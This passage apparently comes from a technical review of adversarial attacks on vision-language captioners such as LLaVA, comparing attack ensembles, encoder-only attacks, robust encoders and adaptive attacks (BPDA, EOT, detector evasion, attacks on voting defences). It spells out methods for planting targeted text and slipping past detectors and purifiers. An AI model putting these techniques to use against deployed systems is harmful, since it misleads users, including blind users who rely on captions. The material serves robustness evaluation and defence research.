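With the original encoder, both attacks reduced the undefended captioner's score to roughly its minimum at 4/255, so testing them only there would have made them look equally good. An attack must at least break the undefended model, but doing so is poor evidence that it can find a defended model's weaknesses. At 2/255, the older attack left FARE-4 with about nine tenths of its clean score, which makes the problem look nearly solved.

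The captions, the precision and the starting points all changed in this comparison, so it can't show which mattered most. The difference was smaller on VQAv2 questions, where FARE-4's accuracy at 4/255 was 29.8% under the older attack and 21.4% under the ensemble.

Malik and colleagues came closer to separating the causes in a 2026 test. They attacked LLaVA on 500 COCO images at 8/255 with a single attack much like the ensemble's first round (100 APGD steps at half precision against one human caption). FARE-4 scored 48.6 points under this attack and 17.9 under the full ensemble, while the original encoder scored 6.3 and 1.6. The later rounds removed about three fifths of FARE-4's apparent gain over the original encoder. That is the same share as in the OpenFlamingo test, even though the single attack here ran at half precision. Low precision can't explain why the older attack on OpenFlamingo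 was weak, since that attack already used the higher precision. The ensemble's additional captions and starting points are the likelier explanation for the difference.

Attack strength also mattered more than the budget. Doubling the budget from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered FARE-4's score under the single attack by 18.7 points, from 67.2 to 48.6. Switching to the ensemble at 8/255 lowered it by another 30.6 points. These scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2024, because Malik and colleagues retrained FARE-4 for larger images (336 by 336 pixels) and trained LLaVA with the new encoder.

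### Attacking only the encoder

To compute a gradient through the whole captioner, the attacker has to run the language model and store its intermediate results at every step. An attack on the encoder alone avoids this. The attacker looks for a perturbation that moves the encoder's vectors far from those of the clean image or, in a targeted attack, towards those of another image.

Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured how much memory and time an attacker saves by attacking only the encoder. They tested two undefended models, Granite-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, whose encoders hold 14% and 18% of the parameters. The attack on the encoder used 13% to 16% of the memory on an 80 GB graphics processor, while an attack on the whole model used 44% to 47%. For Qwen2.5-VL, the attack on the encoder produced an adversarial image in about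 100 seconds, whereas the attack on the whole model had not succeeded after more than 20 minutes. These results are little help in judging which attack is stronger, because the paper gives success rates only for the attack on the encoder.

Those rates differ greatly between the two goals. A small language model judged whether the one-sentence description of each attacked image differed in meaning from that of the original. At a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), it found a difference for at least 93% of images on each of the four models tested. In the targeted test, the description had to match that of another, randomly chosen photograph, which worked for 41.2% of images on Granite-Vision but only 2.0% on Phi-3.5-Vision.

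Zini and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusion that Phi-3.5-Vision is highly robust to targeted attacks. Quadrupling the budget to 0.20, which makes the noise obvious, left the success rate at 1.6%. An attacker with the larger budget can still use every perturbation the smaller one allows, so a flat rate suggests that the search is failing. One possible reason is that the published pseudocode moves each pixel in proportion to its gradient rather than by a fixed amount in the gradient's direction. If the gradients are small, many pixels may never come near the limit of the larger budget.

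The attacker also has to choose which of the encoder's vectors to move. Mei and colleagues argue that moving the class token, the encoder's summary vector, is a poor way to attack a captioner that reads the patch vectors. They derive that, with n patches, a disturbance aimed at the class token affects the patches at most about 3/√n as much as an equally large disturbance aimed at them directly. CLIP's encoder has 256 patches at its usual resolution, so the limit is about 3/16, or 19%. FARE's training uses this weaker attack, so an evaluator shouldn't reuse it as the test.

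They also prove that a linear connecting layer can't erase a change in the patch vectors. If the patch vectors change by 10 and the layer's smallest singular value (the least by which it stretches any vector) is 0.5, its output changes by at least 5. This gives the attack only limited support, because LLaVA-1.5's connecting layer isn't linear, and a change of 5 may just turn "sofa" into "couch" instead of making the caption false.

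Mei and colleagues report that the method removes 94.5% of undefended captioners' performance in about an eighth of the time that the ensemble needs. This is weak evidence of its strength against a defended captioner, since even the older single attack reduced the undefended OpenFlamingo's captioning score to near zero at 4/255.

Measurements on the encoder can understate how much an attack harms captions. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked ImageNet images at 4/255 and measured the average squared distance from the original CLIP's vector for the clean image. It was 903.8 for plain CLIP and 81.9 for FARE-4. FARE-4's distance is already 47.6 on clean images, so the attack adds only 34.3, yet LLaVA with FARE-4 loses 60% of its captioning score at the same budget. These distances cover only the class token, so they may miss larger changes in the patch tokens.

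An attack that fools the encoder doesn't always spoil the captions either. When Cui and colleagues attacked CLIP with a method called C&W, the share of images that CLIP matched with the right caption fell from 63.3% to 13.9%. PGD had a similar effect, lowering it to 11.8%. But LLaVA still captioned 33.0% of the C&W images correctly, which was close to its score on clean images and far above its score on PGD images. Their C&W setting only required a wrong caption to score slightly higher than the right one, so the vectors may have kept most of the information about the picture.

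Encoder attacks also have difficulty planting a specific message, because they need target vectors and no ordinary photograph with the natural caption "Please reset your password" exists to supply them. An attack on the whole captioner can search for any vectors that produce the sentence, including ones that no photograph would give. A low success rate for targeted attacks on the encoder is therefore weak evidence that an attacker can't plant a message.

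Attacks on the whole captioner miss failures on other tasks because they optimize for only one. Mei and colleagues found that images made to spoil captions did little harm to answers about the same images, and vice versa, while perturbing the encoder's vectors damaged both. This doesn't matter if the robustness claim covers only captions, but testing a captioner that also answers questions requires a separate attack for each task. Attacking the whole model can also take so much computation that an evaluator has to stop too early, which may have happened with Qwen2.5-VL.

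An evaluator can combine the encoder attack with the attack on the whole captioner by running the encoder attack first and starting the second attack from the resulting image. If the evaluator keeps the worst caption from either stage, the combined attack does at least as much damage as the encoder attack alone.

### When more effort stops helping

No finite test can prove that an attack has found the worst perturbation, but an evaluator can check whether more work lowers the score further. The evaluator should decide beforehand how small a drop to ignore, for example less than one CIDEr point on average over 500 images. The evaluator then doubles the number of steps, attacks the same images again and keeps the lower score for each. If ten images each lose 50 points and the rest stay the same, the average falls by one point, so another doubling is worthwhile. If the average falls by only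 0.2 points, more steps alone probably won't help much.

A flat curve for one attack doesn't show that the attack is strong enough, because it may be stuck. Mei and colleagues report that their encoder attack depends little on the number of steps, but it may still miss the perturbation that harms the caption most. The evaluator should next try other human captions, random starting points, single precision and a different loss, and accept the score only if none of these lowers it by more than the limit. The captions are a sensible place to start, because the ensemble results suggest they matter a lot.

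Different attacks can agree on a score that is much too high if they share a limitation. Malik and colleagues tested a robust captioner of their own with APGD, C&W and a smoother variant of C&W at 8/255 and got consistent results, which makes it unlikely that the captioner resists only APGD. But in the same paper, moving from single APGD to the ensemble lowered this captioner's average captioning score from 65.3 to 43.5.

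Another check is to increase the budget. The robust score should fall as the budget grows and reach the floor once the attacker can change each pixel to any value, because they could then replace the photograph with a different one. If the score levels off well above the floor, the attack is failing, and its results at small budgets are also suspect.

For targeted attacks, the success rate can stay at zero while the attack is making progress. Suppose the target has five tokens and the attack raises the probability of each from 0.1 to 0.4. The loss falls from 11.5 to 4.6, but if another word has a probability of 0.5 at every position, the captioner still never writes the target. The evaluator should therefore keep running the attack as long as the loss is falling. The loss can also stop falling because the defence distorts the gradients, in which case the attack has to be redesigned around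 that defence.

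## Robust pretraining and adversarial training of the whole captioner

FARE keeps its new encoder's vectors close to CLIP's, so developers can put the encoder into an existing captioner without retraining anything else. Malik and colleagues (2026) argue that this closeness to CLIP limits how robust the encoder can become. They instead start with an encoder that learned to resist attacks while training on a huge collection of images and captions, then train the rest of the captioner to work with it.

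### Does staying close to CLIP limit robustness?

Suppose again that an altered image z lies within the budget of two similar photographs, and that CLIP's vectors for the photographs are 10 apart. If a new encoder stays within 1 of CLIP's vector for each photograph, its own two vectors are at least 8 apart. The vector it gives z must then be at least 4 away from one of them, so an attacker can move that photograph's vector by at least 4 by changing the photograph into z, however long the developer trains. An encoder that doesn't have to match CLIP could give the two photographs closer vectors.

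The limit is real, but it may not explain FARE's scores, since FARE also trains for only two passes over ImageNet. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues treat this short schedule as part of the same constraint, because it is meant to preserve what CLIP has learned.

Sim-CLIP offers a partial test of whether the tie to the original CLIP or the training matters more. The 2026 study counts Sim-CLIP among the methods tied to CLIP, but Sim-CLIP's loss has no term that keeps clean vectors near the original ones. Malik and colleagues also retrained LLaVA with each encoder, so a mismatch with the language model can't explain a low score. Sim-CLIP-4 still scored only 15.0 on COCO under the attack ensemble at 8/255, compared with 17.9 for FARE-4. Removing the tie from the loss is evidently not enough to make the captioner robust, and the amount and kind of training probably matter more.

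### Encoders that meet attacks from the start

Zeyu Wang and colleagues introduced the AdvXL encoders in 2024. In pretraining, an attack perturbs each image so that it matches its caption less well, and the encoder learns to match the perturbed image to its caption. A frozen CLIP text encoder produces the caption vectors. AdvXL-H (632 million parameters) and AdvXL-G (about a billion) then go through a second round of adversarial training on ImageNet's classes. AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H skip that second round.

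An existing LLaVA cannot use the vectors that any of these encoders produces, so the developer repeats LLaVA's ordinary training. The first step trains the connecting layer on images with captions. The second trains that layer and the language model on questions and instructions about images. Neither step uses adversarial images.

Repeating this training for every candidate encoder is expensive, so Malik and colleagues propose a cheaper test to run first. They freeze the candidate encoder φ and fit a single matrix W that maps its vectors to CLIP's:

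minimize over W: average of 1 − cos(φ_CLIP(x), W φ(x))

They then perturb each image with a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255, designed to lower its similarity to the right class name, and classify it by comparing W φ(x) with CLIP's vectors for the class names. This test is easier to satisfy than FARE's loss. An encoder whose vectors were CLIP's rotated by 90 degrees would pass perfectly, since W can undo a rotation, but it would be useless in an unmodified captioner.

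In *Robust-LLaVA*, which used the same test, the AdvXL encoders classified 40% to 85% of attacked images correctly, depending on the dataset. ViT-B/16 and ResNet-101, two smaller networks adversarially trained only on ImageNet, stayed below 60% on every dataset. The test therefore favoured the encoders that later did better in LLaVA. However, the 2026 study tried only three of the tested robust encoders in LLaVA, and the two that did best there, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, don't appear in the published test results. This is too little evidence that the test can rank good encoders.

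### The scores, and what explains them

These are the CIDEr scores on 500 COCO images. The attacker has the weights of the complete captioner, including its retrained language model, and both attacks use a budget of 8/255:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Adversarial training | Clean | Single APGD | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 121.3 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 77.3 | 29.3 | 11.3 |
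| FARE-4 | fine-tuning of CLIP on ImageNet | 108.7 | 48.6 | 17.9 |
| AdvXL-H | web images with captions, then ImageNet | 106.3 | 70.9 | 43.9 |
| AdvXL-G | web images with captions, then ImageNet | 108.4 | 72.2 | 45.3 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web images with captions | 120.3 | 81.0 | 53.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | web images with captions | 122.7 | 87.8 | 57.2 |

AdvXLCLIP-L scores three times as high as FARE-4 under the ensemble and almost matches the original CLIP on clean images. That is a much better combination than any fine-tuned encoder has achieved, although the ensemble still cuts the captioner's score to less than half of its clean score.

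Model size explains little of the gain. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as CLIP and FARE-4, yet it beats FARE-4 by 35.2 points under the ensemble. The larger AdvXLCLIP-H adds only another 4.1 points.

The second round of training on ImageNet does clear harm. AdvXL-H, which went through it, scores 16.3 points lower on clean images and 13.3 points lower under the ensemble than AdvXLCLIP-H, which did not. On TextVQA's questions about text in pictures, clean accuracy is 21.0% for AdvXL-H and 42.3% for AdvXLCLIP-H. This resembles the problem with TeCoA, whose training on class names also discarded details that captions need.

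It is harder to tell whether the robustness comes from the captions or the number of images. Malik and colleagues conclude that captions are the critical factor and that scale without them is insufficient, citing the low scores of ViT-B/16. But ViT-B/16 is a smaller network trained on about a million images, so it had neither captions nor scale. Separating the two effects would require an encoder adversarially trained on billions of images without text, which the study doesn't include.

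*Robust-LLaVA*, by an overlapping team, put the AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G encoders into LLaVA in 2025. An appendix of the 2026 study repeats its scores under the encoders' names, so the 47.1 for Robust-LLaVA-G at 8/255 and the appendix's 47.1 for AdvXL-G are the same measurement. The 45.3 in the table above comes from a new captioner, for which the team trained a small set of added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole language model. The two scores are close, so how the language model is trained seems to matter little.

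The 2025 paper also tested giving LLaVA both the robust encoder and the original CLIP. On clean COCO images, the pair scored 125.9, almost as high as CLIP alone. But a single APGD attack at 4/255 lowered the score to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone. The language model receives both sets of vectors, so an attacker only has to corrupt CLIP's.

### Adversarial training through the captioning loss

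Even when the encoder is robust, the connecting layer and the language model have been trained only on clean images. Malik and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training of the whole captioner. For each training image, they used three steps of PGD at 4/255 to search for a perturbation that makes the correct answer less likely, then updated the captioner to make that answer more likely for the perturbed image. FARE's training attack only changes the encoder's output vector, whether or not the caption changes.

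With the original CLIP encoder, this fails badly. The average clean score on COCO and Flickr30k drops from 100.3 to 54.8, and the captioner gains no robustness. (The paper gives the average score under the ensemble as 0. Its scores for the two datasets, 1.3 and 0.4, average 0.8, which is no better.)

A likely reason is that the encoder stays frozen during this training. If the attack destroys most of the information in CLIP's vectors, the language model can't recover it, and learns to rely less on the image and more on what captions usually say. But freezing can't be the whole explanation, because *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training recipe that lets the encoder change slowly, also reports a "completely crashed model" when training started from ordinary CLIP.

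The same training works with AdvXLCLIP-L, but the gain is small. The average captioning score under the ensemble rises from 41.6 to 43.5. Accuracy on questions about images improves more, from 25.9% to 30.2%.

The training may lower scores on clean images by more than Malik and colleagues report. They say the average clean captioning score falls from 96.1 to 92.1, but their scores for the two datasets after training, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8. On COCO, the training raises the score under attack by 3.0 points and lowers the clean score by 7.5, so the weighted average used earlier improves only if more than 71% of the images are adversarial. A developer who can run a larger encoder would do better to switch from AdvXLCLIP-L to AdvXLCLIP-H, which raises both scores.

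The gain is also small enough for chance to matter. Training with one PGD step gave 42.1, three steps gave 43.5 and five gave 42.7. There is no obvious reason for five steps to be worse than three, so differences of about a point may be noise. However, the trained version was 3 to 4 points ahead on COCO at each of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

The study also compared which parts to train and when. These are the average captioning scores under the ensemble at 8/255, all with AdvXLCLIP-L:

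| Stages with adversarial images | Encoder frozen in the second stage | Encoder trained in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | – |
| Second stage only | 43.5 | 35.1 |
| Both stages | 42.0 | 36.8 |

Adversarial training of the whole captioner, including the encoder, leaves it less robust than no adversarial training at all. The encoder learned its robustness from a vast number of varied images, and a short training run on a much smaller set seems to undo part of it. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend freezing the encoder and using adversarial images only in the second stage.

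### Adversarial training in both stages

Wang and colleagues trained their own encoder, ΔCLIP, with adversarial images from the beginning. The loss has the same form as TeCoA's, but it compares each image with the captions in its batch instead of 1,000 fixed class names. Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 with two others. With a temperature of 0.1 (a divisor that sharpens the differences), the right caption gets a probability of 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If an attack swaps the first two cosines, the probability falls to 0.24 and the loss rises to 1.41. Reducing this loss trains the encoder to undo the swap. The other half of the loss does the same for each caption, comparing it with the images in the batch.

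The training data was DataComp-1B, a collection of images from the web. Half of the captions were the original web texts and half were synthetic. To save computation, most of the training used small images and weak attacks:

| Image size (pixels) | PGD steps | Budget | Images processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 × 112 | 2 | 4/255 | 5.12 billion |
| 224 × 224 | 3 | 4/255 | 512 million |
| 336 × 336 | 4 | 8/255 | 128 million |

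ΔLLaVA is a captioner that joins ΔCLIP to a language model through ordinary LLaVA training. Δ²LLaVA-4 and Δ²LLaVA-8 are also trained on adversarial images in the instruction stage, the first with three PGD steps at 4/255 and the second with five at 8/255.

Wang and colleagues ran the attack ensemble on 500 COCO images for the untargeted test. For the targeted test, they ran 5,000 APGD steps with six target texts on ten images each. The first three columns of scores are CIDEr:

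| Captioner | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | Targeted success, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, original CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 100% |
| LLaVA, FARE-4 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 65.0% |
| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 55.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA-4 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 | 20.0% |
| Δ²LLaVA-8 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 3.3% |

Pretraining also accounts for most of the robustness gain against untargeted attacks. ΔLLaVA beats FARE-4 by 46.0 points at 8/255, and the second stage adds at most another 4.9. Part of the difference from FARE-4 may come from ΔCLIP's larger network, larger input images and final training at 8/255.

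The second stage helps far more against planted messages. At 16/255, the target text appears in 55% of ΔLLaVA's outputs but in only 3.3% of Δ²LLaVA-8's (2 of 60). A developer who fears planted text more than vague captions might accept the 11.5-point loss on clean images. Testing with only untargeted attacks would have missed most of this benefit.

These scores can't be compared directly with those in the 2026 study. FARE-4 scores 30.4 at 8/255 here and 17.9 there, even though both papers used the ensemble. The image samples and the versions of FARE-4 differ, and the attacks may not have been equally effective. ΔLLaVA's 76.4 is therefore not evidence that ΔCLIP is more robust than AdvXLCLIP-H, which scored 57.2 in the harder test.

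The two papers also disagree about whether to freeze the encoder. Wang and colleagues kept training it in the second stage, at a twentieth of the learning rate used for the rest of the model, and still gained robustness. Such a low rate may change the encoder too little to harm it. But they didn't test a frozen encoder, which might have worked even better. The 2026 study compared the two, so its advice is safer to follow.

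### Attacks that write on the picture

Among the images from the targeted attacks at 16/255, Wang and colleagues noticed that those made against Δ²LLaVA contained parts of the target text as visible lettering. The attack only adjusts pixel values to make the model more likely to output a sentence such as "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", with no explicit objective to produce letters. The model seems to ignore most faint noise, so the attack makes the sentence more likely by writing parts of it in the picture.

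The paper shows only a few examples, but they suggest that the gradients of these models carry useful information about the content of the image. If the defence had only made the gradients useless, the attack would more likely have produced formless noise.

A sighted user may notice the lettering and see that it caused the strange caption, but a blind user can't. A captioner that reads the text aloud without indicating that it is written in the picture could still mislead a blind user. The researchers suggest training on images with misleading text as a further defence, but they haven't tried it.

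### The costs

ΔCLIP took about a week to train on a TPU v4-512 pod, a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Training needed about 18 billion gradient computations, counting one for each PGD step and one for each weight update, which is roughly 640 times as many as FARE's fine-tuning. The difference in total compute is smaller than this because most of ΔCLIP's training images were small, but few teams can afford to train such an encoder.

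Most developers will therefore depend on encoders that others have released. AdvXL and AdvXLCLIP are public, so a developer only has to train LLaVA, though adversarial images multiply the computation this takes several times. With three PGD steps, each update takes four gradient computations instead of one. Training Δ²LLaVA-8 with five steps took about a day and a half on 32 GPUs. Developers of captioners that don't use CLIP have to replace the encoder chosen for their model, and both papers tested mainly LLaVA-1.5.

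Robust encoders can also do worse on ordinary bad photographs. Malik and colleagues measured how much LLaVA's COCO score falls between the mildest and the most severe level of several kinds of image damage:

| Damage | Original CLIP | FARE-4 | AdvXLCLIP-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 61% |
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 95% |
| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 31% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 3% |

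Fog and low contrast shrink the differences in brightness that make up a picture. An encoder that has learned to ignore small differences may then miss what the picture shows. For someone who takes photographs in poor light, this failure could matter more than any attack, and the clean COCO score doesn't measure it.

### Who has tested these models

All the robust scores in this section come from researchers presenting their own defence. Malik and colleagues tested encoders that another group had trained, which gives some protection against biased testing, but they also used those encoders to build the captioners their paper recommends. *Double Visual Defense* isn't a fully independent check on AdvXL either, because Zeyu Wang and Cihang Xie worked on both.

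Attackers have good reason to try more than the standard ensemble on these captioners. Replacing the single attack with the ensemble lowered AdvXLCLIP-L's COCO score from 81.0 to 53.1 at the same budget, and neither paper reports whether running the ensemble for more steps would lower scores further. Attackers could also start from an encoder attack, or repaint a few patches as CaptionFool does, which none of this training covers.

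## Adapting the attack to the defence

A gradient attack on a captioner works only if the gradient points towards images that the captioner describes badly. Some defences make the gradient zero, random or misleading, so the attack fails and the robust score stays high even though many such images remain within the perturbation budget. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who knows how the defence works can often recover a useful gradient, so a fair test needs an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence.

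Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found three common causes of gradient masking in defences for image classifiers: steps without a usable derivative, randomness, and long computations whose gradients vanish or explode. A captioner that filters or cleans its images may have all three, while a fine-tuned encoder such as FARE's has none of them built in. Training alone can also cause masking, because a network can learn gradients that make the attack used in its training less effective without becoming robust.

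### A stand-in for a step without a derivative

A filter might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the image reaches the encoder. Values of 121, 122 and 123 would all become 128. A tiny change to such a pixel doesn't change the filter's output, so the derivative is 0 and PGD leaves the pixel unchanged.

The usual answer is the backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the image through the real filter g on the forward pass, but replaces g with a similar function that has a useful derivative when computing the gradient. If the filter's output looks much like its input, the simplest stand-in is the identity, which returns its input unchanged:

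∇ₓ L(g(x), y) ≈ ∇_z L(z, y), computed at z = g(x)

Suppose the gradient at the filtered value of 128 is negative, so a darker pixel would raise the loss. With a step of 3/255, the attacker lowers the original value from 122 to 119. The filter now outputs 112 instead of 128, so a change of 3 levels becomes one of 16. If a pixel starts at 128, changes of up to 4/255 have no effect after filtering, because every value from 124 to 132 rounds to 128. The filter removes some of the perturbation and enlarges the rest, and BPDA lets the attacker find the pixels where it enlarges changes.

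The real filter has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in on both passes, the attack was many times less effective against one defence and failed completely against another. BPDA tends to need more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

Evaluators sometimes use the identity when they could compute the real gradient. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) re-tested a classifier whose defence adds noise to the image and then removes it with a neural network. The defence's designers had used the identity in place of the network when computing gradients, and measured 69.7% accuracy under attack. The network has a usable gradient, and an attack that used it lowered the accuracy to 33.7%.

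When a defence cleans the image in several rounds, the attacker can also use the intermediate images. Croce and colleagues attacked one such defence by averaging the classifier's gradients over the images from successive rounds, which pushes all of them towards the wrong class. With 1,000 steps, the attack lowered accuracy from a reported 51.0% to 3.7%.

### Averaging over the defence's randomness

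If a defence adds new random noise to every image, the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it. Expectation over transformation (EOT), mentioned earlier, uses the average gradient over many draws instead. With r for the random draw and K independent draws r₁ to r_K, it is

∇ E_r[ L(x + δ, y; r) ] = E_r[ ∇L(x + δ, y; r) ] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ ∇L(x + δ, y; rₖ)

Suppose that eight draws give gradients of −3, 5, 2, −2, 4, −1, 3 and 0 for one pixel value. An attacker who computes only the first gradient would make the pixel darker, but the average gradient is +1, so making the pixel brighter raises the loss on average.

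Averaging the gradient over more draws makes sign errors rarer. If the gradients follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, a single draw has the wrong sign 37% of the time. The average of 25 draws has a standard deviation of 0.6 and the wrong sign about 5% of the time. If every pixel value behaved like this and had a true gradient of the same size, one step would raise the loss by 26% of the possible amount with a single draw and by 90% with 25 draws. Using 25 draws requires 25 gradient computations per step instead of one.

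One defence that Athalye and colleagues tested randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers had attacked it using a small set of fixed resizing and padding patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%. The resulting perturbations worked for those patterns and few others. The designers dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack with EOT and reduced accuracy to 0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the classifier got it wrong in all ten trials.

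An evaluator can also measure how much of the robustness comes from randomness by fixing the random seed, so that the defence makes the same draw every time. For one defence, Croce and colleagues measured 58.4% accuracy with randomness and 56.4% without it. A captioner's final robust score should be averaged over several captions per image, generated with new random draws that were not used in the attack.

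### A shorter or recomputed gradient path

Diffusion purifiers, such as DiffPure, add noise to an image and run a denoising network many times to remove it, ideally along with the perturbation. To compute the exact gradient, the attacker has to work back through every run of the network. Over 100 steps, the gradient shrinks to about 0.003% of its original size if each step multiplies it by 0.9, and grows almost 14,000-fold if each step multiplies it by 1.1. The attacker's computer may also run out of memory, because the calculation needs the intermediate results from all 100 steps.

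Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem. The attacker stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. For example, storing every tenth result means keeping 10 results throughout and recomputing 10 at a time, so memory holds at most about 20 results instead of 100. The recomputation adds roughly one extra forward pass. Checkpointing gives the exact gradient, but doesn't stop it from vanishing or exploding.

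A shorter path can help with both problems. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, describe BPDA with the identity as ineffective against diffusion purifiers. Instead of the deployed purifier, they attacked one that uses DDIM, a faster denoising method, and averaged the gradient with EOT. At 4/255, the resulting images fooled classifiers behind various other purifiers 80.4% of the time on average. The classifier stayed the same throughout, so the attacker knew everything except the deployed purifier, and didn't need its gradient.

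Athalye and colleagues also describe a way around the purifier, called reparameterization. The attacker searches only among images that the purifier would leave unchanged, so the gradient no longer has to pass through the purifier. In practice, the purifier may still alter these images slightly. This happened with Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. In theory, the attack should always have succeeded, but the defence's imperfect search altered the adversarial images, so Athalye and colleagues used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

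Tests of diffusion purifiers improved gradually. According to *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), most earlier work on defences treated BPDA as the strongest white-box attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used exact gradients with EOT and found the purifiers DiffPure and GDMP less robust than their designers had claimed. *ADBM* (2024) used an attack that combined checkpointing with many EOT draws and many iterations, and DiffPure with 100 denoising steps still kept 45.8% accuracy. Purification therefore seems to do more than mask gradients, at least under that attack.

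However, a purifier that is hard to attack can easily be mistaken for a robust one. *DiffAttack* (2023) found that purifiers that add only a little noise are vulnerable, and attributes this partly to their gradients being easier to compute. A longer purification process may therefore lose some of its apparent advantage as attackers get better at computing its gradient.

### Getting past a detector

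If the captioner has a detector that blocks suspicious images, the attacker has to change the caption without setting off the alarm. With D for the detector's alarm score and τ for its threshold, the untargeted attack becomes

maximize L(x + δ, y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and D(x + δ) ≤ τ

PGD can't enforce the second limit by clipping pixel values, so the attacker adds a penalty to the objective:

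L(x + δ, y) − λ · max( D(x + δ) − τ, 0 )

The penalty is 0 below the threshold, where a lower alarm score brings no benefit. Simply subtracting λ · D can lead the attack to the wrong image. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the attacker has found these three images:

| Image | Caption loss | Alarm score | Loss − 5D | Loss − 20D | Penalty only above 0.5, λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False caption, blocked | 9 | 0.8 | 5 | −7 | 3 |
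| False caption, not blocked | 5 | 0.4 | 3 | −3 | 5 |
| True caption, not blocked | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 |

Only the second image is a successful attack, and only the last column gives it the highest value. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) calls an objective consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack. An attack with an inconsistent objective can fail even with a perfect optimizer, so more optimization steps won't fix it. The penalty version also needs a large enough λ, because with λ = 5 the blocked image would get 7.5, which is higher than the successful attack's value.

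A change to the image that raises the caption loss can also raise the detector's alarm score. Suppose the gradients of the caption loss and the alarm score are (3, 4) and (0, 1) for two pixel values. The attacker can remove the part of the caption gradient that points along the alarm gradient, which leaves (3, 0). A small step in this direction raises the caption loss and hardly changes the alarm score. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) uses orthogonal steps like this one to evade detectors.

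An attacker can also copy the features of an ordinary image. Tramèr and colleagues perturb an image until its internal features in the network match those of a clean image from a different class. A detector that relies on those features can then miss the attack. Aafaq and colleagues' attack on captioners, which gives one image the encoder features of another, could evade detection in the same way. A detector that examines the pixels directly may still detect the noise.

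Adding a term to the loss isn't always the right way to adapt an attack. Croce and colleagues tested AID-purifier, which alters each image until a detector finds it less suspicious, then passes the result to the classifier. Its designers had tried an attack that optimised a weighted mix of the classification loss and the detector's output, and it did no more damage than an attack that ignored the defence. The system never blocks an image, so the attacker gains nothing by evading the detector. Croce and colleagues instead used BPDA to attack the final classification through the purifier. This lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 (a collection of small labelled photographs) to 43.8%, below the 49.3% that the same classifier scored under attack without the purifier.

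### Attacking a vote

Some defences combine several captions, which may come from differently noised copies of the image or from different wordings of the prompt, as Xu, Luo and Liu (2026) propose in *PDA*. Suppose a system generates five captions and returns the most common description. An untargeted attack changes three of them to "a train", "a pizza" and "a man surfing", while the other two still mention a dog on a sofa. Most of the captions are now false, but the system still returns the dog on a sofa because the false captions all differ.

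The attacker should therefore push the captions towards the same false text ŷ. If tₖ is the prompt or noise behind the k-th caption, one objective is

minimize (1/K) Σₖ L(x + δ, ŷ; tₖ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

An attack that minimises this average can keep lowering the loss on captions that already read "a train" and neglect the one that would decide the vote. To focus on the remaining captions, the attacker can use a loss that stops counting a caption once the false text leads by a set margin, as in Show-and-Fool. The attacker needs only three of the five captions, so it can ignore the two that are hardest to change. If the system draws new prompts or noise for every image, the attacker also needs EOT.

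For captions, Xu and colleagues use a language model to merge the answers into one text instead of counting votes. The evaluator should score this merged caption, since it may keep a false detail even when most of the original captions are correct.

### What happened to defences for image classifiers

The best record of how published defences hold up against adaptive attacks comes from research on image classifiers. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, that were all presented as robust to white-box attacks, without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients, and adaptive attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The other two, whose claims held up, used adversarial training.

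Designers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost none did so in 2017, one third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues selected 13 defences from recent conferences, almost all of which had undergone an adaptive evaluation, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. Many designers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without changing it to suit their own defence.

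Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an optimization for every image, either to clean it or to adjust the classifier. All nine had overestimated their robustness. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| What the defence does | Reported accuracy | Re-tested accuracy | Same classifier, no defence | Inference time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes two altered copies of the image agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
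| Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Reverses the attack using similarities between images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
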